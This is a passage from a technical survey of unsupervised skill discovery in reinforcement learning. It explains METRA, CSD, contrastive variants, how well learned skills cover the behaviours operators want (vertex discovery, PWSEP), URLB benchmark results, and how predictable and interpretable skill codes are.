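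d(s, s′) = (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s)).

For a single variable, this is the difference between the actual and expected value, divided by the standard deviation and then squared. Suppose the gripper's position typically varies by 2 cm per step and the box's by 0.1 cm. An unexpected movement of 1 cm then has a distance of 0.25 for the gripper but 100 for the box. As the robot gets better at pushing, the box moves more often and its spread increases. If the spread reaches 1 cm, the same push has a distance of only 1, and other changes start to become more rewarding by comparison.

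This measure isn't a true distance, because it can make a detour shorter than the direct route. Park and colleagues prove that this does no harm. If the measure gives 10 from A to C, but only 2 from A to B and 2 from B to C, the constraint on φ already limits the gap between φ(A) and φ(C) to 4.

In a simulated task with a robot arm and a movable object, CSD learned to push the object in many directions without being told to attend to it, while LSD and DIAYN moved only the gripper. CSD's distance also doesn't depend on the choice of units, because rescaling a variable rescales its spread by the same factor.

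But CSD measures difficulty by rarity. A wave of the arm that the robot has never tried can count as "hard" even if it would be easy to learn. The distance also keeps changing during practice, so an operator would have difficulty predicting which behaviours will be in the final set.

### Temporal distance: METRA

A third option is to use the *temporal distance* between two states, which is the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other. It doesn't depend on units or on whether the agent observes joint angles or camera images. If crossing a room takes at least 200 steps, the two sides are 200 apart, however similar they look.

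Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) use this distance in *METRA*. They start from the fact that mutual information compares two distributions over pairs of states and codes: the pairs that really occur together, p(s, z), and the pairs that would result from shuffling the codes, p(s)p(z). It measures the difference with a quantity that ignores distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. METRA replaces this with the Wasserstein distance W, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The result is called the *Wasserstein dependency measure*:

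I_W(S; Z) = W(p(s, z), p(s)p(z)).

In the example of two codes and two spots on the floor, shuffling puts each code at each spot half the time, so half the probability must move from one spot to the other. If only movement between states counts, the measure is 0.5 for spots one step apart and 50 for spots 100 steps apart, while the mutual information is 0.69 nats in both cases.

Computing this measure directly is impractical, so the researchers simplify it in four steps.

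1. A standard theorem (Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality) turns the search for the cheapest way of moving probability into a search for a scoring function f(s, z). The measure equals the largest possible value of E[f] over real pairs minus E[f] over shuffled pairs, provided that f never changes faster than the distance.
2. They write the score as a product, f(s, z) = φ(s) · ψ(z), and limit how fast φ and ψ can change separately. With enough dimensions, such a product can approximate any continuous score.
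3. They consider only the last state of each episode, s_T, and set ψ(z) = z. Because the codes average to zero, the term for shuffled pairs vanishes, leaving E[φ(s_T) · z].
4. The starting state doesn't depend on the code, so they can subtract φ(s₀) · z without changing the average. The difference splits into a sum over steps:

(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z = Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)) · z.

Each term of the sum becomes the reward for one step:

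r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

This is the same reward as in LSD. The difference lies in the limit on φ, which must not place two states further apart than the number of steps between them. Checking every pair of states would be hopeless, but it is enough to check adjacent ones:

‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 whenever the agent can get from s to s′ in one step.

If two states are k steps apart, their points in the latent space are at most k apart, because each step adds at most 1 to the distance.

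Consider an episode of 50 steps with a code of length 1. A robot that travels steadily in the direction of its code can earn up to 1 per step, or 50 in total. A robot that twitches back and forth between two adjacent states earns at most 1 on the way out and loses the same amount on the way back. However long it twitches, its total never exceeds 1. Under DIAYN with two codes, either robot could earn about 35. (METRA's training discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, which changes its two totals to about 40 and 0.2.)

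The reward also encourages different behaviour under different codes. A robot that walks east earns the full reward if its code points east, half if the code points 60 degrees away from east, and a negative reward if the code points west. If it walked east under every code, the rewards would cancel out across codes.

METRA alternates between adjusting φ to increase the reward on stored experience, with a penalty when φ places adjacent states more than 1 apart, and training the policy on the resulting reward. With only a few latent dimensions, φ tends to encode whatever takes the most steps to change. The METRA paper proves a simplified version of this. Under strong assumptions, including a linear φ, a squared form of the objective finds the directions in which states are most spread out in time, much as principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most.

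### From poses to walking, using only images

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods. The ant and half-cheetah received 29 and 18 state variables, respectively. A four-legged robot, a humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen received only 64-by-64-pixel colour images. After training, the researchers ran 48 randomly chosen codes and counted the one-unit squares of floor that the robot visited. In the kitchen, they instead counted how many of six tasks, such as moving a kettle or opening a microwave, the arm happened to complete. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

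METRA had the best coverage in most environments. It was the only method that learned to move around in varied directions from images, with both the humanoid and the four-legged robot. Methods that simply seek out new states did poorly on the ant, apparently because there are always more combinations of joint angles to try. These methods had an advantage in the comparison, because their coverage included every state they had visited during training.

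The floor in the images had a colour gradient to indicate the robot's position. On a plain floor, two distant places might look identical, and φ could hardly map them to points far apart.

METRA chooses the code for reaching a goal g from state s with nearly the same rule as LSD, z = (φ(g) − φ(s)) / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖, and needs no further training. It recomputed the code at every step for the walking robots, but in the kitchen, keeping the first code for the whole episode worked better. Goals for the ant lay up to 50 units away along each axis, and those for the humanoid up to 10. METRA did best on all five goal-reaching tasks, ahead of LSD, DIAYN and LEXA, which was designed for reaching goals.

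The paper lists several limits. METRA makes few training updates for each step of experience, with one for every 16 steps in the image-based walking robots, so it probably needs more experience than necessary. The simplified objective favours movement in a straight line through the latent space, which may exclude some behaviours. The method also assumes that the environment's rules don't change and that the agent can observe everything relevant. The paper does not test it on very different problems such as Atari games.

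### Is it really the distance?

In *Can a MISL Fly?*, where MISL stands for "mutual information skill learning", Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue that mutual information explains most of METRA's success. That success had seemed to show that mutual information was the wrong objective.

Zheng and colleagues begin with the limit on adjacent states. Because METRA applies a single penalty weight to all pairs, they treat the limit as holding only on average, and prove that the average squared gap should then be exactly 1. On a trained ant they measured 0.988, with individual gaps spread around that value. If the limit holds only on average, 50 is not a strict maximum in the example above, though twitching still earns only as much as a single step. Their analysis leaves out a rule in METRA's training that lets a short gap offset a long one by only 0.001. They omit it because this amount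 is so small, but a smaller amount makes the limit stricter, so METRA is probably closer to the original constraint than they suggest.

They then compare METRA's training of φ with *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. A contrastive lower bound on the mutual information between codes and transitions is

I(S, S′; Z) ≥ E[(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z] − E[ln E_z′ e^((φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z′)],

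where z′ is a code drawn at random. The first term is METRA's reward. The second penalises steps that are long in the latent space, and for short steps the penalty is approximately the squared length divided by twice the number of dimensions. METRA's own penalty has the same form. With two dimensions the predicted factor is 0.25, and the researchers measured 0.23.

However, the policy is trained only on the first term. Zheng and colleagues call the second term "anti-exploration" and show that leaving it out amounts to maximising mutual information minus another information term.

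*Contrastive Successor Features* (CSF) trains φ directly on the contrastive bound and gives the policy METRA's reward. A network predicts the robot's total future movement through the latent space as a vector, rather than predicting future reward as a single number. The dot product of this vector and the code gives the expected reward. CSF removes three of METRA's settings and adds one.

Across six environments with ten seeds each, CSF and METRA performed about equally well. CSF matched METRA's coverage in four, did much better in a task with a robot arm and a bin, and did worse with the four-legged robot. It was better than METRA at reaching goals with the ant, but somewhat worse with the four-legged robot, the humanoid and in the kitchen. The goal-reaching test measured how long the agent stayed at the goal, which is stricter than checking whether it ever got there. Neither method worked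 reliably in a game with discrete actions, changing room layouts and a limited view.

The ablations, in which the researchers changed one part at a time on the ant, are more informative than the overall comparison:

- Replacing METRA's loss for φ with the contrastive one made no difference to its performance.
- Putting the "anti-exploration" term back into the policy's reward made CSF fail to discover skills.
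- Replacing the product (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z with other ways of comparing transitions and codes was disastrous.

The first result supports the view that METRA doesn't need the Wasserstein distance. But the second shows that maximising the mutual information bound alone still fails, which was the original objection in the METRA paper. The third suggests that the difference between consecutive states is essential. Park and colleagues had found something similar with LSD, whose coverage dropped sharply when they removed the difference, the product or the limit on φ.

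CSF therefore arguably still uses a distance. Its contrastive penalty keeps consecutive states close in the latent space, so a long displacement still takes many steps. The two papers disagree about the best theory, but both methods reward the robot for travelling far in a direction set by its code.

### What each distance leaves out

More important for an operator, this reward favours behaviours that reach states many steps apart. Suppose a robot can bend its knee fully in 5 steps and cross a room in 200. Under temporal distance, the two ends of the room are 40 times as far apart as the two knee positions. If the code has only two numbers, φ will use both to represent the robot's position on the floor. This happened when METRA was trained on the ant and the humanoid. LSD uses a different distance, but its representation also left out the angles of the ant's leg joints, because the legs have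 to swing back and forth for the body to keep moving.

This is useful for sending the robot places, but much less useful for making it wave, nod or loosen its grip, since each of these takes only a few time steps. A larger set of codes helps somewhat. With discrete codes, METRA also learned backflips and still poses. But Zheng and colleagues found that both METRA and CSF are sensitive to the number of dimensions, so the designer's choice of that number also affects what the robot learns.

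Control over speed is a less obvious omission. With continuous codes, LSD and METRA use only the direction of the code and always reward going further. An operator can choose where the robot walks, but a slow walk gets less reward than a fast one, so it is unlikely to be among the skills. With Cui and colleagues' velocity discriminator, a slow walk can get as much reward as a fast one if the discriminator can easily tell them apart. They also chose its measurements explicitly, so an operator could see the choice and object to it.

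Temporal distance is also a poor guide to changes that are hard to undo. A robot can knock a cup off a table in a few steps, but may need hundreds to clean up, and can't make the cup whole again. Distance in METRA's latent space is the same in both directions, so it can be no larger than the shorter of the two temporal distances, as Park and colleagues note. The intact cup and the broken one are therefore close together, although most people would consider breaking a cup far more important than walking across the room. Park and colleagues suggest allowing the distance to differ by direction. This would capture how hard it is to go back, but would still give the robot no reason to prefer the intact cup. Other methods address this by deriving the distance from language or human judgement.

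## Coverage: whether the wanted behaviours are among the skills

An operator can only choose a behaviour that the agent has learned. Researchers use the word *coverage* for different things. A set of skills has *state coverage* if the skills together visit all the states, or a large share of them. It covers the *optimal policies* if, for every reward that depends only on the state, one of the skills earns as much as any policy could. It covers the *wanted behaviours* if it includes every behaviour its operators will ask for.

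Papers on skill discovery mostly report state coverage, such as the number of floor squares a robot visits. An operator needs the skills to include the wanted behaviours, and state coverage does not guarantee that.

### Three buttons and three rooms

Consider an agent that faces three buttons. Pressing one sends it to a room, where it stays, with these probabilities:

| Button | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
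|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.3 |

If the agent has learned to press button A under one code and button B under another, it has full state coverage, because it sometimes ends up in each room. But an operator who wants it in room 3 can get it there only 10% of the time with either skill. Pressing button C, which neither skill does, would get it there 30% of the time.

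If the agent also learns to press C, its skills include an optimal policy for every reward that depends on the room. They still leave out some behaviours that an operator might want. For example, a night guard should perhaps turn up in rooms 1 and 2 equally often. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B would achieve this, with a 45% chance of each room. But no reward for the rooms makes the coin toss better than both A and B. If being in either room earns a reward of 1, for instance, the coin toss earns 0.9 on average, and so do A alone and B alone. A set of skills can therefore include an optimal policy for every such reward without including the coin toss.

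On the other hand, an operator who only ever wants the agent in room 1 needs only button A.

Distinguishable skills may not even cover much of the state space. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) gives the example of a maze in which each skill occupies a single cell, so ten skills cover only ten cells.

### Policies as points in a polytope

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach and colleagues) treats each policy's state occupancy as a point in space. In an environment with three rooms, the point's three coordinates are the fractions of time the policy spends in each room. These add up to one, so all conceivable occupancies form a triangle. Each corner represents a policy that spends all its time in one room.

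The agent can't reach the corners of this triangle, because no button leads to any room with certainty. It can reach the points for A, B and C, and it can reach every point between them by choosing among the buttons at random. The achievable occupancies therefore form a smaller triangle inside the large one. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, they form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and corners (called *vertices*). Any mixture of two achievable occupancies is also achievable, because the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start of each episode to decide which policy to follow. A single policy can always produce the same occupancy without the coin.

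A policy's score is the average reward under its occupancy. On a shape with flat sides, this kind of score always reaches its maximum at a vertex, although other points may tie with it. Conversely, for every vertex there is some reward that makes it the best point. A set with one policy for each vertex therefore contains an optimal policy for every reward. Eysenbach and colleagues call finding the smallest such set the *vertex discovery problem*.

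### Why mutual information leaves out a button

The mutual information between states and codes can be written as an average distance from the centre of the skills:

I(S; Z) = Σ p(z) × D(ρ(s | z) ‖ ρ(s)).

Here ρ(s | z) is the occupancy of the skill with code z, ρ(s) is the average occupancy of all the skills, and D(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Maximising mutual information therefore favours skills whose occupancy is far from the average.

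This pushes the skills to the vertices. If an agent has one code for A, one for B and one for a coin toss between them, and uses all three equally often, the mutual information is 0.21 nats. The coin toss contributes nothing because its occupancy equals the average. If the agent instead splits the coin toss's share of practice equally between A and B, the average stays the same and the mutual information rises to 0.31 nats. The same argument applies to any skill that isn't at a vertex, so every skill learned by exactly maximising mutual information is at a vertex and is therefore optimal for some reward.

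But the skills need not include every vertex. When the agent uses A and B half the time each, the average occupancy is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The divergence of A from this average is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.31,

and by symmetry the divergence of B is also 0.31. For C it is only 0.15. Practising C would therefore lower the mutual information, and if the agent used all three buttons equally often it would fall to 0.24. The best solution is never to press C, even though C is the optimal policy for anyone who wants the agent in room 3.

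Making the agent use three codes equally often, as in DIAYN, would not teach it to press C, at least without DIAYN's bonus for random actions. Pressing A under two of the codes and B under the third gives 0.28 nats, which is still more than the 0.24 from using all three buttons.

### Counting the skills

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that all the skills in use must have the same divergence from the average state occupancy, and that no other policy can diverge more. This generally limits the number of different skills to |S|, the number of states. The average occupancy has |S| − 1 free coordinates, since they must add up to one, and the common divergence is one more unknown. Each skill in use adds an equation setting its divergence equal to the common value. After |S| skills, the equations determine all the unknowns, so a further skill could fit only by coincidence.

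Without such coincidences, there are at most |S| distinct skills. The paper's condition is that the vertices are not "concyclic", meaning roughly that not too many of them lie on one circle, with the radius measured by divergence.

The number of vertices can be far larger. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state has |A| choices in each of |S| states, so there are |A|^|S| such policies, and in some environments each one is a separate vertex. With 10 states and 4 actions, there can be over a million vertices but at most 10 skills.

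According to this analysis, once the agent has found the skills that maximise mutual information, extra codes only produce copies of them. Long or continuous codes therefore don't give the agent the unlimited number of skills that earlier researchers had hoped for. The limit on the number of skills isn't the only obstacle. In the three-room case, that limit would allow three skills, but the agent learns two.

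Eysenbach and colleagues also considered two simple remedies. The first is to learn a separate policy for reaching each combination of state and action, but this can still miss the best policy for a reward that several states share. The second is to include actions in the mutual information, which raises the limit to |S| × |A| skills, but the additional skills may differ only in their actions. In an example with three states and six vertices, the second remedy found three vertices, the same number as the original method.

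The proofs assume a finite number of states and treat every skill as if it had its own network. In practice, one network produces all the skills and may be unable to represent some occupancies, which would leave holes in the polytope or split it in two. The paper leaves open whether practical algorithms learn as few distinct skills as the theory predicts. For a robot with continuous joint angles, the limit of |S| skills means little, but the theory gives no reason to expect the robot to learn all the optimal policies.

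### A good place to start training

The same paper proves a more encouraging result for people who are willing to train the agent further. It supposes that an agent starts from some occupancy ρ, learns what the reward is and then moves to a new occupancy ρ*. The cost of adapting is

(the best possible score − the score of ρ*) + D(ρ* ‖ ρ),

and the agent chooses ρ* to make this as small as possible. The part in brackets is the *regret*, the reward that the agent still misses after adapting. The divergence is a charge for moving away from the starting point.

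The theorem states that the starting point with the lowest cost under the worst possible reward is the average occupancy of the skills that maximise mutual information, and that this cost equals the maximum mutual information. In the three-room case, the average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). Whatever the reward, an agent that starts there can switch to the best button and have no regret, at a cost of 0.31 if that button is A or B and 0.15 if it is C. The worst-case cost is 0.43 for an agent that starts by always pressing C, and 1.46 for one that starts with A, because B might turn out to be the best button.

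Maximising mutual information pushes skills apart, towards the extremes. As they move outwards, their average settles at a point from which even the furthest policy is not too far away. This is like choosing a site for a fire station so that the most distant house is as close as possible.

The adaptation step is highly idealised. The agent moves directly from one occupancy to another, as if the effect of each policy change on the states it visits were already known. A real agent has to gather data, estimate its occupancy and adjust the weights of a network. Eysenbach and colleagues describe their version as a very strong hypothetical algorithm. The result is also of little use to an operator who wants to choose a behaviour directly, because the average occupancy comes from picking codes at random.

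### Adapting from a single skill

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Task Adaptation from Skills*, object that most practical methods pick one learned skill and train it further, rather than starting from the average. A more relevant measure of how far the agent must adapt is then the divergence between the optimal occupancy and that of the nearest learned skill. If the agent has learned A and B, and the operator wants room 3, this divergence is 0.43 for either skill.

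Yang and colleagues also drop the assumption that limits how many vertices can lie on one circle. Without it, several sets of skills can tie for the highest mutual information, and some of these sets may contain near-duplicates. To choose among them, they propose a measure called LSEPIN. It is calculated by finding the mutual information between the state and whether a given skill is running, then taking the lowest value across all the skills in the set. If two skills are nearly the same, it is hard to tell from the states which of the two is running, so LSEPIN tends to be low.

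The paper proves that a higher LSEPIN could reduce the worst-case adaptation cost under certain conditions, including a large state space and an optimal occupancy far from the average. But LSEPIN is only used to choose among skill sets that already maximise mutual information, so it can't bring back button C.

### Replacing divergence with distance

To reach the missing vertices, Yang and colleagues replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the Wasserstein distance, as METRA does. Substituting it into the formula for mutual information isn't enough on its own, because the result still favours only the skills furthest from the average. If moving between any two rooms counts as a distance of 1, A and B are each 0.35 from their average and C is 0.2 from it, so C is again left out.

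A better objective, WSEP, adds up the distances between all pairs of skills. In the three-room case, A and B are 0.7 apart, and C is 0.45 from each of them. An agent with three codes gets a total of 1.6 by using all three buttons, compared with 1.4 for using A twice and B once, so it learns to press C.

But the agent loses the skill the operator wanted when it is given a fourth code, because it then gets 2.8 by using A twice and B twice, and at most 2.75 by using all three buttons. Yang and colleagues likewise find that WSEP can learn duplicate skills and miss some vertices, although it can find more of them than maximising mutual information does. They also show that a larger total distance doesn't always make adaptation easier.

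Their final algorithm, PWSEP, avoids duplicates by learning one skill at a time. Each new skill has to be as far as possible from every *mixture* of the skills already found:

maximise over z: min over λ of W(ρ(s | z), Σⱼ λⱼ ρ(s | zⱼ)),

where the weights λⱼ are not negative and add up to one. If the agent has found A, it next learns B, which is further away than C. At that point C is still 0.2 from the nearest mixture of A and B, and copies of A or B are at distance 0, so the agent learns C. Every achievable occupancy is now a mixture of the three skills, and the search is complete.

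Yang and colleagues prove that this procedure finds every vertex in as many rounds as there are vertices. It therefore solves the problem Eysenbach and colleagues left open, and gives at least one optimal policy for every reward that depends only on the state. It doesn't give every optimal policy when there are several, and it would still leave out the night guard's coin toss.

The guarantee also requires finitely many states and actions, an exact measure of distance, and a perfect search in every round. The number of rounds can be enormous. In the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions, the agent might have to learn over a million skills. That many would be hard for the algorithm to learn and useless to a person choosing among them.

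If training stops early, the choice of distance determines which skills the agent has. In the three-room case, two rounds might leave it with A and B. If room 3 were ten times as far from the other rooms as they are from each other, the agent would learn C straight after A. The paper acknowledges that choosing a suitable distance may require strong prior knowledge, and it leaves practical algorithms that learn the distance to future work.

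*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) proposed a solution before PWSEP. It showed that vertex discovery is equivalent to finding a *convex coverage set*, a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every weighting of chosen features of the environment. According to Yang and colleagues, its method also finds all the vertices but learns more policies than necessary.

### The rewards that people actually have

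Few operators need an optimal policy for every conceivable reward, because most rewards are of no interest to anyone. For example, a reward could assign a random number to every combination of joint angles, and its optimal policy would look like complicated twitching.

Ji and colleagues show that, in a finite environment, an agent's empowerment in its starting state guarantees a minimum benefit from adapting to an unknown reward, provided that the distribution of rewards is *isotropic*, meaning that no direction in the space of rewards is more likely than another. Without this condition, the benefit can be zero.

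A robot at a panel of switches that are not connected to anything, for example, has high empowerment because it can set them in many distinguishable ways. That ability would be useful if rewards were spread over all the possible settings, but it is useless if people only care whether the robot brings them coffee.

Learning more skills can also mean learning more unwanted ones. *COLLIE* (2026), a paper on guided skill discovery, warns that many of the skills learned without guidance may be irrelevant or even harmful to later tasks. State coverage does not distinguish useful skills from harmful ones, since a robot can increase its coverage by falling down a staircase as well as by exploring it.

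### What the standard benchmark measures

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, the source of most of the experimental evidence on whether skills are useful. Its 12 tasks require a two-legged walker to stand, walk, run and flip, a four-legged robot to stand, walk, run and jump, and a robot arm to reach four different positions. The mixture-code method DiMS later did well on this benchmark.

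After practising without a reward, the agent has 100,000 steps to learn each task. With a skill method, it uses the first 4,000 to choose a code. The researchers compare its final score with that of a standard algorithm trained on the task for two million steps.

In an early comparison by Laskin and colleagues, skill methods as a group did worse than both methods that seek out situations the agent predicts badly and methods that try to visit varied states. After practising with DIAYN, the walker did worse at flipping, running and standing than one that had not practised at all, scoring 352 at flipping against 538. Laskin and colleagues state that no skill method was best on any task, but in their results APS, a skill method that also rewards the agent for visiting varied states, had the highest score at flipping, 638.

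The best of the methods reached between 40% and 70% of the standard algorithm's score on the benchmark. In 9 of 18 comparisons, performance stayed the same or got worse with longer practice.

### What Contrastive Intrinsic Control changed

In *CIC*, Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave several explanations for the weakness of skill methods. One was the familiar problem that recognisable skills need not be varied. Another was that most methods used codes that were too small. If an agent has more behaviours than codes, some codes produce several behaviours.

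The researchers also pointed to a difference in when episodes end. In the original DIAYN experiments, falling over could end an episode, which gave the agent a hint about what people want. In the benchmark, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, even if the robot spends most of them on the ground.

To test this, Laskin and colleagues trained a one-legged hopper in both kinds of environment. When falling over ended the episode, DIAYN earned a fair amount of the task's reward, but an agent that received a constant reward of 1 per step earned more. When episodes had a fixed length, both agents scored close to zero. Much of the hopping that DIAYN had appeared to discover by itself may therefore have come from the rule that falling over ends the episode.

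Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC) uses codes of 64 numbers. One network turns each pair of consecutive states into a vector, and another turns the code into a vector. Contrastive learning trains both networks to match the pairs of states with the codes that produced them. The policy's reward is an estimate of entropy, based on how far the vector for the latest pair of states lies from its nearest neighbours. The agent therefore gets more reward for movements unlike its others.

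CIC scored 79% higher than APS, the best earlier skill method, and 18% higher than ProtoRL, the best earlier method of any kind in the comparison. These figures average the middle half of the runs, with ten random seeds per task. Codes with fewer than about ten numbers did poorly, and 64 numbers worked best.

This need not contradict the theory that more codes don't help, because the theory describes skills that exactly maximise mutual information, and CIC doesn't train its policy to do that. Its reward has no term for the code, so the same movement earns the same reward under every code. In experiments, adding such a term didn't improve the average result, which was 0.78 without one. The average was 0.62 with the discriminator's score, 0.71 with a similarity score, and 0.77 with a bonus for the discriminator's uncertainty.

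CIC's success suggests that varied practice matters more for later training than a strict link between codes and behaviours, but an operator who chooses behaviours by code relies on that link. Laskin and colleagues describe most of CIC's skills as rather chaotic, although some codes produced recognisable balancing, walking and flipping.

CIC chooses a code by setting all 64 numbers to the same value and trying a series of values, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, up to 1. The researchers found that this worked best when only 4,000 steps were available, and that the choice of code could make a large difference to the score. But this search covers only a few points along one diagonal of a 64-dimensional cube. The skill a person wants could be almost anywhere else in the cube, and the benchmark would not show whether it exists.

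### Newer results

Scores on the benchmark have since risen considerably. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reached nearly optimal performance using only camera images. In its experiments, skill methods tended to explore less and fell behind on the walker and the four-legged robot.

Skill methods then caught up on tasks where robots receive their joint angles and other state variables directly. *Constrained Ensemble Exploration for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2024) and *AMPED* (2025), which balances exploration against differences between skills, each reported the best results in its own comparison. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) clearly beat APT, the strongest pure exploration method in its comparison, which scored about 68%.

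These papers are hard to compare because they choose codes differently. CIC tries out a series of codes, whereas *Constrained Ensemble Exploration* picks one at random and trains the policy with it. In its main comparison, *AMPED* picks a new code at random every 50 steps, even while the agent is learning the task.

If the code is chosen at random, a high score is no evidence that any of the skills resembled the task. The agent may have learned to balance and coordinate its legs during practice, which would make every later task easier whichever code was chosen. The benchmark would be more informative for an operator if researchers froze the policy, searched the codes thoroughly and reported how many of the 12 tasks at least one skill could already do. Even then, it would cover only tasks that researchers picked in advance, and none of them involves carrying a fragile object or keeping out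 of someone's way.

Other recent work measures coverage directly, without further training. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) introduces GenDa, an extension of METRA. The behaviour that a code produces changes during training, so old recordings end up with the wrong labels. GenDa relabels each recording with the code that currently best fits its movement. In tests with four random seeds, it covered more states or tasks than METRA, CSF, CIC and DIAYN in every environment. It also learned meaningful skills for a simulated dog and fish, which the other methods failed to do.

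The same paper calls state coverage necessary but insufficient. "Necessary" is arguably too strong for an operator with modest needs, like the one who only wants room 1, but the evidence for "insufficient" is convincing. The researchers trained an agent with METRA from a single starting point, then placed it elsewhere on the floor. Given the same codes, it no longer followed the same paths, so the measured coverage held only when the agent began from the starting point used in training.

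## Predictability and interpretability: whether a person can know what a code does

Even if a robot has learned the behaviour an operator wants, the operator still has to know which code produces it. They could watch every skill once and write a guide to the codes. The guide would be useful only if each code kept producing the behaviour listed for it, and it could be much shorter if the codes followed a pattern.

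### Four properties of a readable code

Four properties would help the operator:

- *Repeatability*: the same code has the same effect each time. If code 3 made the robot turn left yesterday, it does so today.
- *Smoothness*: nearby codes have similar effects, so a small change to the code makes a small change to the behaviour.
- *Disentanglement*: each part of the code affects one separate aspect of the behaviour. For example, one number sets the speed and another sets the direction.
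- *Nameability*: people who watch the skill agree on a description of it, such as "walks backwards".

Smoothness and ease of naming do not always occur together. Ten unrelated tricks may be easy to name even though their code numbers follow no order. When a single number gradually changes a whole-body wriggle, the code is smooth, but people may have no word for what changes.

Training with a discriminator doesn't provide most of these properties, even if the discriminator is perfect. Suppose a code has two parts, each a whole number from 1 to 4, and each of the 16 codes sends the robot to its own square on a 4-by-4 floor. The mutual information is then ln 16, or 2.77 nats, however the codes and squares are paired. One part of the code sets the row and the other sets the column in only 1,152 of the 16! (about 21 trillion) possible pairings. Changing either part by 1 always moves the destination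 to an adjacent square in only 8 of them. Disentanglement and smoothness would therefore be very unlikely if nothing else in training favoured them. Nameability isn't guaranteed either, because 16 distinct contorted poses would also reach 2.77 nats.

Training only partly guarantees that a code will produce the same behaviour each time. A perfect discriminator can infer the code from the state, but an observer who knows the code can't necessarily predict the state. For example, code 3 could send a robot to the kitchen on some days and to the bedroom on others, as long as no other code sends it to either room. DIAYN also rewards random actions, which encourages a skill to wander over a whole region.

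### Why a guide may not fit the next training run

The numbering of discrete skills is arbitrary, so there are 10! = 3,628,800 equally good ways to number ten of them. Suppose an engineer writes a guide to what each code does, then retrains the robot from new random weights, and it happens to learn the same ten behaviours. If every numbering is equally likely, on average only one of the guide's ten entries will still be correct.

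Continuous codes have a similar problem when their distribution looks the same from every angle, as with METRA's codes of length 1. If R is a rotation, then

(Rφ(s′) − Rφ(s)) · Rz = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

Rotating the latent space and the codes together changes neither METRA's reward nor any latent distances, so φ still obeys its constraint. The code (1, 0) might therefore send an ant east after one training run and north-west after the next. The same is true of reflection, so turning the code clockwise might turn the ant's path anticlockwise.

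A guide to what each code does in one training run is easy to correct for another if the codes are pairs of numbers and the runs differ only by a rotation or reflection. Watching the agent's behaviour under two codes is enough to correct every entry, provided the codes don't point in the same or opposite directions. If the runs instead share ten skills that are numbered differently, a person would have to watch nine of them, since the tenth follows by elimination.

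Separate runs may not learn the same skills. In *Neuro-Symbolic Skill Discovery for Conditional Multi-Level Planning*, Aktas, Gamsiz and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to sort the same unlabelled demonstrations of a robot arm into five codes. Only 27 networks put all the demonstrations of each skill under a single code, although on average 97% of a skill's demonstrations shared a code. These networks were all given the same behaviours to sort, whereas robots that practise without demonstrations also have to find the behaviours.

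A code's effect can drift even within a single training run, so a guide to what each code does can become outdated. An engineer can avoid this by keeping the trained network unchanged, or by writing a new guide whenever they train it further.

### IBOL: compressing behaviour into independent numbers

Some methods are designed to make codes more readable. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery with Bottleneck Option Learning* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2021) introduced one such method, IBOL, which has two phases.

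In the first phase, the robot learns to follow requests. Each request contains one number between −1 and 1 for every state variable, giving the direction in which that variable should change. The reward is the dot product of the request and the actual change over ten steps. Kim and colleagues call the resulting low-level policy a *linearizer* because it makes the robot's response to requests roughly linear.

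In the second phase, the researchers train three networks together. One issues varied sequences of requests, another compresses the resulting states into a code z, and a third learns to reproduce the requests from that code. The objective is the average over time steps t of

I(Z; Gₜ | Sₜ) − β × I(Z; S₀, …, S_T),

where Gₜ is the request at step t and β is a weight. The first term keeps information in the code that helps to reproduce the behaviour. The second term removes other details of the states, and is the "information bottleneck" after which the researchers named the method. In practice, they implement it by pushing the codes towards a normal distribution whose numbers are independent of one another, which should encourage each number to represent something different.

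Kim and colleagues calculated how much information one number of the code contained about the robot's final position that the other didn't. IBOL scored higher than DIAYN and two other methods on all four simulated robots they measured, even when the other methods used the same linearizer. In plots of the ant's paths, the relation between code and direction also looked simpler with IBOL than with other methods. When the researchers removed information about the ant's position and used a one-number code, raising the number from −4 to 4 gradually changed the direction the ant faced, which is some evidence of smoothness.

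It is less clear that IBOL gives people axes they would choose. Rotating a normal distribution with independent numbers gives another normal distribution with independent numbers, so the code could have one number for north-east and another for south-east when the operator would prefer north and east. Kim and colleagues left interpretability out of their measurements because, if data points fill a circle evenly, infinitely many pairs of axes describe them equally well. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Francesco Locatello and others to argue that this kind of penalty cannot achieve disentanglement.

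IBOL needs relatively little advance information about the state. The designer has to supply a list of variables that it makes sense to ask the agent to increase, but doesn't have to say which of them matter or what range each can take. Camera images don't provide such a list, because making a single pixel brighter is rarely a useful goal. Kim and colleagues name images as a challenge for future work.

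### DUSDi: one part of the code for each part of the world

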